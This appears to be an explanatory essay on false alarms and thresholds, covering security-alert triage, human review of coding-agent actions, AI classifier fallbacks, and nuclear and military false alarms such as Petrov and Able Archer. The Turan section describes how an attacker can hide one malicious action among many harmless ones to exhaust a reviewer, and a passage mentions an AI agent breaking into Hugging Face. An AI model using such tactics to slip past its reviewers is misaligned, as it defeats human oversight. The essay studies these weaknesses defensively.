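Their main worry was over-reliance, which they rated a greater risk than invented facts. If the model labels an alert harmless and the analyst accepts that, nobody looks at it again and an attack may go unnoticed, whereas a false alarm at least gets a second look. One security chief described the change as going "from chasing ghosts to missed attacks".

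The plan depends on people continuing to check carefully. In the earlier example with a d′ of 2, lowering the threshold to catch 77 attacks in 100 instead of 44 increased the false alarms from 1,570 to 10,240. Suppose that at the higher threshold, analysts recognise 95% of the real attacks the agent flags, and so stop about 42. At the lower threshold, they would have to recognise at least 54% of the flagged attacks to stop as many. If the extra 8,670 false alarms make them careless enough to fall below that, the more sensitive agent leaves the company less safe.

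This loss of attention after repeated false alarms is called the cry-wolf effect. Xiong and Zhang describe a version of it among programmers, who switch off warnings when a scanner produces too many. They cite evidence that 50.8% of these suppressions no longer hide any warning, because the code has changed, but could hide a real flaw later. Security analysts also report exhaustion from false alarms in some studies, but Thurner and colleagues note that practitioners interviewed by Kokulu and colleagues didn't consider false positives a primary problem.

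Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without checking it, can develop when the machine is usually right. A manager told Thurner and colleagues that people skip one review because the tool has been working well, "then they skip it again and again". A few participants admitted that they didn't always check a model's output, and blamed time pressure, fatigue, inexperience and the model's convincing explanations for wrong answers. Asking a model to explain its verdict may therefore make a wrong verdict more persuasive.

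These are self-reports, and they don't show how quickly performance declines. Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment in which junior and senior analysts sort alerts under time pressure, with and without a model's help. A company could run a similar test by mixing known attacks into its analysts' normal workload and counting how many they miss as the number of false alarms grows.

A warning also has to reach someone who can respond. According to the cybersecurity training site TryHackMe, when an AI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face, the company's automated detection system detected the attack by combining scattered signs. But it didn't raise the alert's priority or page the on-call staff, which delayed the response.

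### A reviewer who gets tired

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) modelled what happens when a guard program sends too many decisions to one human reviewer. The guard checks each action a coding agent tries to take, such as deleting files or publishing new code, and either allows it or refers it to the reviewer. Turan labelled 125 such actions as safe, needing approval or forbidden. The penalty for allowing a forbidden action was 50 times the penalty for referring a safe one. With a perfect reviewer, the penalty was lowest when the guard referred almost every action.

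Turan then assumed that the reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity, and that reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
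| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending fewer actions for review was safer in every case because it left the reviewer some attention for the dangerous ones. An attacker can exploit the reviewer's limited attention by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25 and the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When the guard sent only 26%, the attacker needed about 100 harmless actions before that chance rose above zero.

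These results come from a simulation with no real reviewers, and the simulated reviewer never takes a break. Turan says the decline in safety follows from the assumed fatigue. The best shares of actions to send for review, 64% to 72%, are also no guide for a real workplace, because two thirds of the actions in the test were dangerous. If only 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, a guard that sent 64% of all actions for review would waste nearly all of the reviewer's time.

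Turan also had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. They agreed only moderately about which actions were safe. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Real people may agree more or less. But if they disagree about what counts as a threat, whether some of the guard's alarms are judged false will depend on the reviewer.

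Practitioners are right that human checking can make a low threshold safer, but it takes up reviewers' attention. An agent that asks a person about everything uses its safest response on cases that don't need it. It would do better to ask only when a mistake would be serious and a person is likely to know something the agent doesn't, such as whether the administrator is at a conference.

### A weaker answer instead of a refusal

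Some intermediate responses need no reviewer. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. If they flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and Anthropic told the user.

When flagged requests go to a weaker model instead of being refused, an innocent user still gets an answer. A false alarm therefore does less harm, which justifies a lower threshold for flagging. Anthropic said it had set the classifiers cautiously and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Switching models protects against misuse only if the weaker model can't give the same dangerous help.

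*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch because misuse could be catastrophic. This frustrated many legitimate users. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but the announcement gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from better separation of harmful and harmless requests and how much from a higher threshold for flagging them.

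In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its coding tool, Claude Code. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that allowed the model to search for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Alarms can fall because the definition of a threat has narrowed, even if the detector has not improved.

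Anthropic had also planned to limit Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models without telling the user. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* reports that the company apologised after an outcry and said it would send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and make this visible to the user. A hidden limit may be harder for an attacker to work around, but an innocent researcher could mistake the weakened answer for the model's best work and would then have no reason to report a false alarm.

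## When a defensive response provokes the other side

An agent that advises a government in a crisis can help to create the threat it reports. If the government puts its forces on alert against a harmless neighbour, it may frighten the neighbour into doing the same, and the two may end up in a war that neither wanted. This differs from a false alarm in computer security, where an administrator who is locked out by mistake will be annoyed but won't become an intruder.

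In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explained that many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. People protecting their homes can usually avoid this problem, because barring their windows threatens no one but burglars. But before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy that large could also seize German colonies and trade. The British saw the German fleet as a weapon aimed at them and often overlooked what their own fleet could do to Germany.

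Most network defence, such as isolating one of a company's own machines, threatens nobody outside the company. A protective step risks provoking the other side when it could also be preparation for an attack, such as moving troops to a border or probing a rival's military network.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis compared two accounts of how misjudgement leads to war. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe, but each mistakes the other's precautions for hostility. In the deterrence model, one side is aggressive and takes the other's restraint for weakness.

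| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| **What the other side wants** | Safety | Gains at others' expense |
| **Effect of a show of force** | Frightens it into arming | Discourages it from attacking |
| **Effect of restraint** | Calms it | Tempts it to attack |
| **More harmful error** | False alarm | Miss |

NonZero Newsletter quotes a line from the book on why arming can fail to protect even a peaceful state. States that want to defend themselves get "too much and too little" because they gain the ability to attack, and their frightened neighbours then arm as well.

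Jervis traced the spiral to a failure of empathy. A government knows that its own weapons are defensive and assumes that everyone else knows it too. If a rival objects or starts to arm, the government concludes that only an aggressor would mind. In 1949, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that no nation had cause to fear the NATO treaty unless it was planning aggression, and added the biblical proverb "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". But a Soviet Union that was only frightened would also have objected to the treaty, so the objection was weak evidence of aggressive intent.

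An agent can make the same mistake when it uses Bayes' rule. Suppose it puts the chance that a neighbour is planning an attack at 10%. Its own government moves troops to the border, and the neighbour mobilises. If 90% of aggressive states and only 10% of peaceful ones would mobilise, the probability rises to 50%. But if the troop movement would frighten 60% of peaceful states into mobilising, the probability should rise only to 14%. After a second such exchange, an agent that ignored its own side's actions would report 90% when the right figure is 20%.

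### Adding provocation to the threshold

The cost formula can take the other side's reaction into account. In the earlier example, a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost 100, which put the threshold at about 1%. If a false alarm also has a 30% chance of starting a conflict that costs 100, its expected cost rises from 1 to 31:

C_FA = 1 + 0.3 × 100 = 31

p* = 31 / (31 + 100) ≈ 24%

At a d′ of 2 and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, an agent with the higher threshold would respond to only 3 attacks in 100 instead of 44. But it would respond to only about 5 harmless events in 100,000 instead of 1,570.

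The 24% threshold applies only to responses that the other side can see. A private warning to a minister or a request for more satellite pictures doesn't provoke anyone, so it can be worthwhile even at a probability of 1%.

The deterrence model adds a risk to staying quiet. Suppose a state has no plans to attack. Let s be the chance that a show of force provokes it into a conflict, and r the chance that restraint tempts it into one. If either conflict costs 100, the net cost of a false alarm is

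C_FA = 1 + 100 × (s − r)

With s at 30% and r at 20%, the net cost is 11 and the threshold falls to about 10%. If r is more than one percentage point above s, the net cost is negative and the government should show force regardless of the evidence. Much of the difference between the two models is in which of these probabilities is larger.

The threshold also depends on how well a state could survive a surprise attack. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island and could wait for a hostile power to reveal its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it reacted to much weaker signs. In the example, if better defences reduced the extra harm of being caught unprepared from 100 to 20, while the harm from a conflict stayed at 100, the threshold would rise from 24% to 61%.

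Provocation can also make an inaccurate agent look more accurate than it is. Suppose that only 10 of its 100 alarms are real, and that responding to the other 90 provokes 27 conflicts. The records will show hostilities after 37 of the alarms. If engineers calibrate the agent on these records, they will teach it to overestimate the probability of a threat.

### How a peaceful state can prove it is harmless

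Promises are poor evidence of peaceful intent because an aggressor can make them too. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argues that a state can win trust with a costly signal, a step that a peaceful state is more willing to risk than an aggressive one. For example, reducing an army that could invade a neighbour makes either kind of state more vulnerable, but only the aggressive state also gives up a conquest it wanted. Kydd's main historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev's withdrawals from Europe in the late 1980s, which were often unilateral and eventually persuaded even very suspicious observers that the Soviet Union was no longer expansionist.

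Trust, in Kydd's sense, is the probability that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate the theory with these payoffs:

| Outcome for the state | Peaceful state | Aggressive state |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other side | 1 | 2 |
| Neither side cooperates | 0 | 0 |
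| The other side exploits it | −1 | −1 |

A state's level of trust, t, is the probability it assigns to the other state being peaceful. If peaceful states cooperate and aggressive ones don't, a peaceful state has an expected payoff of 2t − (1 − t) from cooperating and t from refusing. Cooperating is therefore better only if t is above 50%.

States that trust each other less can begin with a smaller step. Suppose they meet twice, and the payoffs in the first meeting are α times those in the second. A peaceful state that cooperates at first expects α(3t − 1), then another 2t from continuing to cooperate with a peaceful partner. If it refuses, it expects αt and then nothing, because its partner takes it for an aggressor. With trust below 50%, it therefore cooperates when

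α < 2t / (1 − 2t)

An aggressive state expects 2αt if it exploits its partner immediately. If it pretends to be peaceful, it expects α(2t − 1) at first and 2t later, when it betrays the trust it has won. It will reveal itself immediately when

α > 2t

If trust is one third, the first step must matter between 0.67 and 2 times as much as the second. An aggressor would also take a smaller step, so it wouldn't show that a state is peaceful, and a larger step is too dangerous for a peaceful state to take. At 10% trust, the range shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.25. Kydd's theory implies that a suitable step exists at any level of trust, but the states have to judge its size more precisely as trust falls.

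Yoder and Haynes tested the theory on 321 people, mostly students, who played for small sums of money. Each player knew whether their own payoffs were peaceful or aggressive, but knew only the odds that their partner's were. Cooperating in the first round was a more reliable signal of peaceful payoffs when the stakes were higher. Fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated at the lowest first-round stakes were peaceful, compared with nearly 85% at the highest. Pairs of peaceful players cooperated most at intermediate stakes, as the theory predicts.

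However, when trust was one third, 60% to 80% of peaceful pairs ended in conflict at intermediate stakes. Each of these players did best when both cooperated, so fear alone was enough to cause conflict. The players were students playing for a dollar, not heads of government, but the conditions were unusually favourable to the theory because the players knew the exact payoffs and odds.

People who receive a costly signal may also give it too little weight. A summary on HKU's *Faculty members* page describes three experiments by Kai Quek in 2016 on signals of determination. More determined players were more likely to send a costly signal, but their opponents didn't give way as the players had expected.

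### Why rivals need to forgive some mistakes

Rivals usually meet many times, so a single false alarm can affect what they do for years. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each player does better by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does. A strategy called tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

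Tit for tat handles mistakes badly. If one player misreads a friendly move as hostile, it retaliates. The other retaliates in turn, and they keep punishing each other alternately until another misreading breaks the pattern. If c is the current rate of cooperation and each player misreads a share ε of moves, the next rate is

(1 − ε)c + ε(1 − c)

In this process, cooperation eventually settles at 50% for any error rate ε above zero, though it declines more slowly when errors are rarer. With 1% of moves misread, cooperation falls to 91% after 10 rounds and 57% after 100.

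The result changes if false alarms and misses have different rates. Two tit-for-tat players then cooperate in the long run at a rate of

miss rate / (miss rate + false alarm rate)

The table applies this to two players who each have a d′ of 2.

| Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Long-run cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 7% | 18% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 16% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 31% | 82% |

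In this game, missing a hostile move can help because it interrupts a cycle of retaliation. Two players who never missed one but sometimes raised a false alarm would eventually stop cooperating altogether. Two agents that lean heavily towards false alarms could therefore ruin relations between two peaceful states.

A player can also forgive deliberately. Molander in 1985, and Nowak and Sigmund in 1992, worked out how often a tit for tat player should forgive a defection. If two players misread 1% of moves and never forgive, they cooperate 50% of the time in the long run. Cooperation rises to 92% if they overlook one apparent defection in ten, and to 98% if they overlook one in three.

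An opponent can exploit too much generosity. In the usual version of the game, a player gets 3 points when both cooperate, 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 when both defect and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Cheating once gains 2 points, but if the other player retaliates in the next round, the cheat loses 3. If g is the chance of forgiveness, cheating pays when

2 > 3(1 − g)

or when g is above one third. If g is above one half, defecting in every round pays better than steady cooperation. Keeping g secret gives limited protection, because an opponent can estimate it by cheating a few times.

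A contrite player who defects by accident accepts the punishment and doesn't hit back. Wu and Axelrod tested generosity and contrition in computer tournaments in 1995. Generosity worked well against strategies that hadn't adapted to errors, but contrition did even better against strategies that had, restoring cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation.

But contrition requires a player to know that it made a mistake. An agent that responds to a false alarm thinks it is answering a real attack, so it will see the other side's retaliation as a second attack. It can be contrite only if someone discovers the error, which is a good reason to keep investigating an alarm after acting on it.

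### 1914, Able Archer and the 1930s

Jervis uses the outbreak of the First World War to show how fear can shorten the time for judgement. Leaders on both sides believed that attacking was easier than defending, and that whichever army moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. Each side knew the other believed this. At sea, by contrast, everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns made attack difficult, and the navies began the war by preparing to defend themselves. The fighting soon showed that trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage on land too. If the generals had known this, they could have waited without giving the enemy a decisive advantage.

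Fear is only part of the explanation, though. Jervis also blames Germany's badly chosen policies and admits that the theory can't easily explain how the same powers had avoided war in earlier crises. German leaders saw war as the best way both to expand and to keep what they had, so we can't tell from their behaviour which they wanted more.

Escalation by both sides doesn't prove that both are peaceful. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera uses "spiral" for any self-reinforcing conflict and treats the security dilemma as only one of three causes. In his later book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Kydd argues that two peaceful states can fall into a spiral, but most spirals involve a state that is a real threat. He includes the early Cold War among these, arguing that a fairly trusting United States faced a suspicious and possibly expansionist Soviet Union.

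Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise held from 7 to 11 November 1983, six weeks after a Soviet satellite system falsely reported American missiles. NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, using new message formats and periods of radio silence. Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack since 1981, under a programme called Operation RYaN, and the exercise matched several of them. A burst of coded traffic between London and Washington the month before was about the US invasion of Grenada, but it may have looked like another sign. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for Britain, agents abroad doubted that NATO would attack but had orders to report what they saw and leave out their analysis.

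During NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983, Soviet commanders put nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. According to a 1989 US memorandum, they also ordered crews to load nuclear warheads onto bombers. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general in Europe, noticed the unusual activity and suggested waiting until the exercise ended to see whether the exercise had caused it. NATO didn't raise its alert level, and the Soviet forces stood down when the exercise finished.

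Accounts still differ on how frightened Soviet leaders were. A CIA assessment from May 1984 concluded that they saw no real danger of imminent conflict. A 1990 report for the president's intelligence advisory board concluded that the fear was genuine. Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence in 1983, later took the view that Soviet leaders may not have expected an immediate attack but thought the situation was very dangerous. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev of the Soviet General Staff said he had never heard of Able Archer, and the historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that the exercise had not brought the world close to nuclear war. Many of the Soviet records remain closed.

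There is stronger evidence that Soviet forces went on alert than that Soviet leaders panicked. Whatever those leaders believed, Perroots was right to ask whether NATO's own exercise had caused the activity, because a NATO alert in reply would have looked like further preparation for an attack. But the 1990 report called his decision to wait "fortuitous" and said he had acted on instinct. His success doesn't prove that waiting would have been safe if the Soviet Union had been planning to strike.

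Britain's policy in the 1930s shows the danger of applying the spiral model to an aggressor. British leaders thought Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. Jervis writes that their policy was well designed for a Germany that wanted peace, but that it "helped destroy Europe". In January 1939, Mussolini told Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that German forces were already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what further weapons could be for.

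France was more suspicious of Germany than Britain was throughout the period between the wars. Jervis suggests that French toughness may have fed German hostility in the 1920s, when Britain's conciliatory approach might have worked better. By the late 1930s, the French view was more accurate. An agent that learned a fixed view of a rival from either decade would have badly misjudged that rival in the other.

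### Does seeing the other side's view help?

In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Brutger and Quek tested whether imagining the other side's view helps to prevent spirals, as it should if spirals come from a failure of empathy. They ran parallel survey experiments in the United States and China, and found signs of security-dilemma thinking in both countries, especially among Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed people's policy preferences, but often towards escalation. According to a summary from HKU, perspective taking can backfire when people feel that their identity or goals are under threat.

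One likely reason is that people who already think a rival is hostile will imagine hostile plans when they try to take its perspective. An AI agent with the same assumption might do the same when told to consider the other side's view. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how the United States and China perceive each other, also warns about the risks of perspective taking.

In surveys from 2020 and 2023, Bell and Quek (2025, *How Intractable is the Security Dilemma?*) reminded Americans and Chinese of things that scholars expect to reduce fear: trade, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, and the way each side's actions can alarm the other. None of these reminders easily reduced people's sense of threat.

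People may also favour the deterrence model when they have little time to think. Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer argue in *Shooting from the Hip* that people favour retaliation when they rely on intuition and diplomacy when they think carefully. Their evidence includes an experiment with time pressure and an analysis of Cold War texts by American officials.

Surveys of the public can't show what leaders would do in a real crisis. But Kertzer (2022) analyzed 162 paired experimental results and found that political scientists tend to exaggerate how much leaders differ from ordinary citizens.

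### Telling fear from aggression

Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, notes that the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it, but that an insecure state calls for more careful treatment. An agent therefore needs evidence of what the other side wants as well as what it could do. Whether such evidence exists depends partly on military technology. Jervis describes four situations:

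| | Attack is easier than defence | Defence is easier than attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Peaceful states act like aggressors, and crises easily become wars | States still alarm each other but can afford to react slowly |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | Aggression is possible, but weapons give some warning | Peaceful states can protect themselves without threatening others |

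When offensive and defensive forces can be told apart, an agent can look for those that would help an attacker more than a defender. Delegates at disarmament conferences between the world wars agreed that these included heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns, because they could break through fortifications. A new railway to a border is more suspicious if it has no commercial use. Fixed forts and early-warning systems are more reassuring because they can't occupy territory.

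These signs can mislead. In 1936, the German foreign minister explained that once fortifications in the west could stop France from entering Germany, countries in central Europe would rethink their foreign policies. Egypt's surprise attack on Israel in 1973 depended on air defences. Jervis also warns that states underestimate how threatening they look to others, so an agent may call a rival's forces excessive when they are a response to its own side's.

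The timing of the other side's moves can help an agent distinguish a reaction from aggression. If a rival mobilises after an exercise begins and stands down when it ends, as Soviet forces did in 1983, the agent has some evidence that the exercise caused the mobilisation. If the rival keeps preparing after the exercise ends, aggression becomes more likely.

An agent can also advise its government to make a small concession and watch the response. Suppose a rival is equally likely to be frightened or aggressive, and the government pulls back a few units. If 60% of frightened states and 20% of aggressive ones would pull back in return, a matching withdrawal lowers the probability of aggression from 50% to 25%, while a refusal raises it only to 67%. Refusal is weaker evidence because many frightened states also refuse, as the peaceful players in Yoder and Haynes's experiment often did. The concession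 must be small enough that the government can withstand the other side exploiting it, but large enough that an aggressor would be reluctant to match it just to win trust.

Frightened states can attack too, so knowing the chance of attack isn't enough to choose a response. If the chance is 30%, a show of force may lower it when the rival is motivated by the hope of an easy victory, but raise it when the rival expects to be attacked first. The agent should therefore report how likely each motive is and how each possible response would change the chance of war.

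## Petrov and other warnings, true and false

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off in a bunker south of Moscow, indicating that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in command, had to judge whether warnings from Oko, a new network of Soviet satellites, were real. The system soon reported more launches, five in all. Petrov correctly decided that it was a false alarm.

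The satellites looked for the infrared light of a rocket's hot exhaust. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed what one of them, Cosmos 1382, could see that night. It was almost 32,000 km up and viewed the missile fields at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana at a grazing angle, which normally kept reflected sunlight out of its sensors. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up. High clouds over Montana would then have reflected sunlight into the sensors, and each new cloud that did so would have looked like another launch.

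This is still an informed guess, because Forden and colleagues had no record of the clouds. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the same fields from a very different angle, which fits this explanation.

If the explanation is right, the five reported launches amounted to one piece of evidence, because anything that caused one false detection by the satellite was likely to cause another. An agent that treated the reports as independent would have become more certain with each one.

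### Petrov's reasons for doubt

Petrov expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, but the system had reported only five. "To launch such an attack, one would have to be completely crazy," he said in an interview carried by the Sun Journal. He also knew the weaknesses of Oko, the warning system. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he spent most of his time improving its software, and the military had put the system into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready.

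Many accounts, including Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, add a third reason, that ground radar showed nothing unusual. But the satellites were meant to give about 30 minutes' warning and the radars only about 15, so the radars couldn't have detected a missile until about 15 minutes after launch. Petrov told the Washington Post in 1999 that he had made his judgement within five minutes, when the radars would have shown nothing whether or not missiles were coming.

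Bayes' rule shows how much each reason could contribute. As an invented example, suppose there was a 1% chance of an American attack in any given year, and the new system was certain to detect one but also raised a false alarm about once a year. A false alarm would then be 100 times as likely as an attack, so the alarm alone would put the probability of an attack at about 1%.

If only 1 in 50 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, the number of missiles then divides the odds of an attack by 25. If the radars would miss 1 attack in 20, their later failure to detect any missiles divides the odds by another 20. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for someone who fears the Americans more and trusts the satellites more.

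| Probability of an attack after | Attack 1% likely per year, false alarm every year | Attack 10% likely per year, false alarm every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm | 1% | 50% |
| Seeing only five launches | 0.04% | 4% |
| Radar silence, after 15 minutes | 0.002% | 0.2% |

Petrov's own estimate was much less confident than most of these figures. Thirty years later, in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he put the odds at 50-50 and said he had never been absolutely sure. He felt relief only after 23 minutes, when nothing had happened. He may have given the number of missiles less weight than it has in the table. For example, if he thought a quarter of attacks might begin with a small strike on Soviet leaders, five launches would only have halved the odds of an attack.

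Even a 50% chance of nuclear attack could have justified Petrov in reporting a malfunction if the Soviet Union planned to retaliate after the missiles landed. It could do little to stop them, so a warning would mainly have given it time to prepare, while a false one might have helped to start a war. If Soviet forces had to launch before the missiles landed or lose the ability to retaliate, failing to report a real attack would have been much worse.

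### How close was a launch?

Historians disagree about which of these situations Petrov was in. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, argues that the Soviet Union had built its forces to absorb an attack and then strike back. At least three levels of command stood between Petrov's bunker and a decision. In Podvig's view, commanders would at most have sent a preliminary command to make the forces ready, and no missile would have launched until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

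Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, thought the danger was much greater. He said that Soviet leaders would have decided to retaliate if they had been told of an attack and given a couple of minutes to respond. Relations were very bad that month because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, feared that the leadership might have decided to attack first.

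Podvig's argument about what Soviet procedure required makes a launch based on one satellite's data unlikely, but it can't settle what frightened leaders would have done if the officer responsible for checking the alarm had told them it was real. Petrov kept a false report from reaching them with his endorsement, though he probably didn't stop a launch that was minutes away.

Petrov's actions that night are uncertain. Forden and colleagues wrote that he took no action, but Petrov told the BBC that he phoned army headquarters to report a malfunction. The alarm may also have gone to the General Staff automatically. Petrov believed that his colleagues, who were all professional soldiers, would have reported an attack.

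### Four other false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a massive Soviet attack. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. The satellites and radars showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) traces the false alarm to software that simulated an attack and had somehow passed from a test into the live display, although newspapers blamed a technician for loading a training tape. A simulated attack is designed to look real, so an agent can't rely on appearance to recognise one. It needs a label that stays with the data or a check against the original sensors.

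In June 1980, a faulty computer chip costing less than 50 cents caused false warnings of incoming missiles in the United States. To check that its lines to other command centres worked, NORAD continually sent them a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally all zeros. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs what happened next from declassified documents. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command showed 2 missiles and then, 18 seconds later, 200. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines.

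Officers could see that the sensors had detected nothing, and NORAD gave the all-clear at 2:28. Yet at 2:49, when every command post reportedly thought the data were wrong, the Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The episode lasted 33 minutes. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false missiles reappeared and the bomber crews started their engines again. Podvig suggests that the checklists lacked an option such as "I don't trust this thing", which operators need in order to act when they disbelieve a warning.

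On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a rocket rising off Norway that resembled an American missile fired from a submarine. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Analysts dispute how serious the alert was. Better radar wouldn't have prevented it, because someone else had the fact that explained the signal, as in the case of the language model that lacked the backup schedule.

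In the fourth case, a ship's crew acted on a false alarm. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The ship's recordings show the airliner climbing, but men in the control room reported that it was descending towards them. Flight 655 didn't answer radio warnings, most of which were sent on a military frequency. The captain fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

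The Navy's investigation concluded that stress and expectation had probably distorted how the crew read their instruments. Once they had labelled the aircraft a fighter, the label influenced what they thought they saw, so their later reports did not independently confirm that it was one.

Fear of missing a real attack also influenced the crew of the Vincennes. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the US frigate Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the Navy had removed the Stark's captain. But counting only lives, if a missed attack would kill 37 people and a mistaken shot would kill 290, the captain of the Vincennes should have fired only if he was at least 89% sure the aircraft was attacking. Even if an attack would have killed all of the roughly 400 people aboard his ship, the threshold would have been about 42%.

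Navies still make this kind of mistake. In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American jet returning from a mission. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), observers on the ship thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, and a data link that helps identify them had been down for about three hours that evening.

### Pearl Harbor and signals lost in noise

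Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic messages. In September, Tokyo had asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships were in which parts of the harbour. On 27 November, Washington sent its Pacific commanders a message explicitly labelled a war warning. The attack still surprised the commanders, and it killed about 2,400 Americans.

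Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) explains the failure to anticipate the attack in terms of signals and noise. The signs of an attack on Hawaii arrived among many others that pointed to Southeast Asia, the Soviet Union or local sabotage. Tokyo was asking about ships in other ports as well as Pearl Harbor, and the war warning named places such as the Philippines and Borneo as likely targets. Tokyo's message about Pearl Harbor stands out now because everyone knows an attack followed.

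Just after 7 a.m. that day, two radar operators on Oahu reported a large group of aircraft. The duty officer, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, knew that American bombers were due from California and told them not to worry. His explanation was reasonable, because the bombers would have produced a radar echo whether or not Japan was attacking. A count of the aircraft, like the count of missiles that was Petrov's best evidence, could have helped distinguish the two possibilities, since only 12 bombers were due and about 180 Japanese aircraft were approaching.

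The historian David Kahn disputed Wohlstetter's account in 1991, arguing that the United States had no intelligence clearly pointing to Pearl Harbor, so better analysis couldn't have revealed the attack. In signal detection theory, this is a disagreement about how much sensitivity the evidence allowed. If Kahn was right, the Americans could have predicted the attack only by collecting more intelligence. They could still have chosen a lower threshold for modest precautions, such as flying more patrols.

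### The 1973 war and the alert before it

In the spring of 1973, Egypt massed forces near the Suez Canal, and a well-placed Egyptian source warned Israel to expect war in May. Eli Zeira, Israel's head of military intelligence, thought war was unlikely. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, ordered a partial mobilisation anyway, which cost at least $10 million. No attack came, and Zeira's reputation grew.

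Egypt massed its forces again in the autumn and said it was an exercise. Israeli intelligence held to "the concept", a theory that Egypt wouldn't fight until it had aircraft and missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria wouldn't fight without Egypt. The build-up was poor evidence against the theory because preparations for an exercise and for an attack would look the same. Egypt had created this adversarial ambiguity deliberately.

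Soviet advisers' families began leaving Egypt and Syria on 4 October, which was harder to explain as part of an exercise. If 1 such build-up in 20 led to war, and families were ten times as likely to leave before a war as before an exercise, their departure would have raised the probability of war from 5% to about 34%.

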